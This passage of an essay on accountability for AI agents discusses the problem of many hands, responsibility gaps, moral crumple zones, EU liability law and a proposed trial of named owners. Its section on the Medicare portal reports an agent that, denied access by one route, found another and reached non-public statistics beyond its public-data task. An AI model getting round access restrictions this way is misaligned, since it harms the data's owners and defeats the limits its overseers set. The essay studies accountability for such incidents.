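Even with perfect records, it may be hard to say who deserves blame. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it can be difficult to find anyone morally responsible for the result. At the network company, one person designed the status field, another approved the agents' permissions, and a third wrote the instructions for the switching agent. Each may have made a small, understandable mistake. Adding agents makes the problem worse, because they do much of the work and cannot sensibly be blamed for it.

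In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns may change in ways neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. If it then causes harm, there is a *responsibility gap*, because it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The gradual change in the meaning of "complete" looks like such a case, since nobody chose it or knew about it.

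Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, was concerned that people would assign blame unfairly. She used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, usually the operator closest to the accident. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors. The autopilot had disconnected, leaving them in a situation that automation had given them little practice in handling.

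The fatal Uber crash of 2018 in Arizona had a similar legal outcome. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless. But they also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

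On line 14, blame would probably fall on the crew leader who didn't take the key and the controller on duty. The crew leader might have stopped fetching keys because the scheduling agent's texts had always been right. The controller might have had far more alerts than anyone could review. Disciplining them would be quick, but the next crew would face the same risk.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

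The best reply to Matthias is that people can decide who will answer for a machine before anything goes wrong. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap develops depends on human choices as well as on how complex the technology is. Employers already answer for many of their employees' mistakes at work, even ones that no manager could have predicted.

The network company can also foresee more than the argument for a gap suggests. It can expect about two harmful actions a day, even though it can't know which crew message an agent will misread next month. If it puts agents to work knowing this, it can fairly be held responsible for that decision. It can also fairly be held responsible for drift, because it could have known that meanings shift and arranged regular checks, though nobody predicted what would happen to "complete".

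This reply is convincing for the duty to explain, repair and compensate, but it doesn't show that somebody will always deserve blame. If the company took every reasonable precaution and a crew member still died, the family may be owed compensation even though nobody acted badly. Punishing the employee closest to the accident wouldn't improve matters, though some people will find it unsatisfying to blame nobody.

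Naming an owner can also create a new crumple zone. If the head of maintenance records must answer for 200 agents but can't stop them, see their logs or refuse a change of model, that person has only been chosen in advance to take the blame. Somebody must also own the connections between agents. The owners of the records agent and the scheduling agent might each assume that checking what "complete" meant was the other's job. Having a single senior owner for the whole process of returning lines to service would make this confusion less likely.

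### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. High-risk uses include safety components in the management of electricity supply. The switching agent might well qualify, but it is less clear whether the records agent would, although its errors can be just as dangerous.

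These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Other laws, such as those on safety at work, apply in the meantime.

To get compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A company that develops an agent for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

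Several of the directive's rules suit failures with many contributors. If more than one company is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect or causal link is likely. A crew member could therefore win without identifying which step in the agents' work went wrong, and a company with poor logs could be worse off than one with good logs.

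Guidance has less force than these laws. The Australian-led *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* doesn't in itself make anyone liable, but a court might consider such guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare system shows how long it can take a company to answer publicly for harm involving its agents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When the agent was denied access by one route, it tried another, and on 18 June 2026 it reached non-public statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It began publicly disclosing incidents involving government websites on 23 September, and its executives later answered questions at an Australian inquiry.

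An investigator might identify the attempt to find another route as the decisive step. The person who set the task had apparently asked only for public data, but somebody had also given the agent the tools and internet access that made the breach possible. OpenAI was responsible for the agent whichever of these mattered most. Responsibility was fairly easy to assign because one company had developed the agent, run it and set its task.

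It was clear who had to explain the breach, but the explanation came late because the Australian agency couldn't demand one until it knew about the breach. If agents had to present an identity that could be traced to an owner, a website's operator could contact that owner about a suspicious visit, but only if the operator noticed the visit. An agent evading restrictions also might not present its real identity.

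By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity, according to The Indian Express. Such notices let organisations check their own records, but they depend on the company that caused the problem finding and reporting it. A legal deadline for notification would therefore be useful even where ownership is clear.

### Evidence that named owners reduce harm

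A named owner with real authority would probably make agents safer, because someone would have both a reason and the means to fix recurring problems. The studies of failure attribution don't test this. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct attribution has not yet been shown to lead to an effective repair.

The network company could run an experiment on work that can't endanger anyone. It could divide its 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 and randomly assign each group to one of three arrangements: only a general department in charge, an owner in name only, or an owner who can stop the agents and has staff to investigate errors. With 200 false records a day across the company, each group would make about 300 in 30 days. Seven groups would make about 2,100, and a 20% improvement would reduce that to 1,680. If errors were independent and the groups did similar work, chance alone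 would very rarely produce such a large difference.

Groups usually differ, and errors often have a common cause, so the company would need to measure each group beforehand and repeat the trial elsewhere. It would also need auditors to check a random sample of records with the crews, rather than rely on the number of errors owners reported, because an owner who feared blame might report fewer without making the agents any safer.

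The most important comparison is between owners with authority and owners in name only. If only those with authority reduced false records, companies would have good reason to give owners more power. If neither kind made a difference, a company might do better to spend the money on guards or better handoffs, although it would still need somebody to answer to the people its agents harmed. Researchers should also record whom companies blame after real accidents. Naming an owner would have achieved little if it only moved the blame from the controller to a middle manager and the same failures kept happening.
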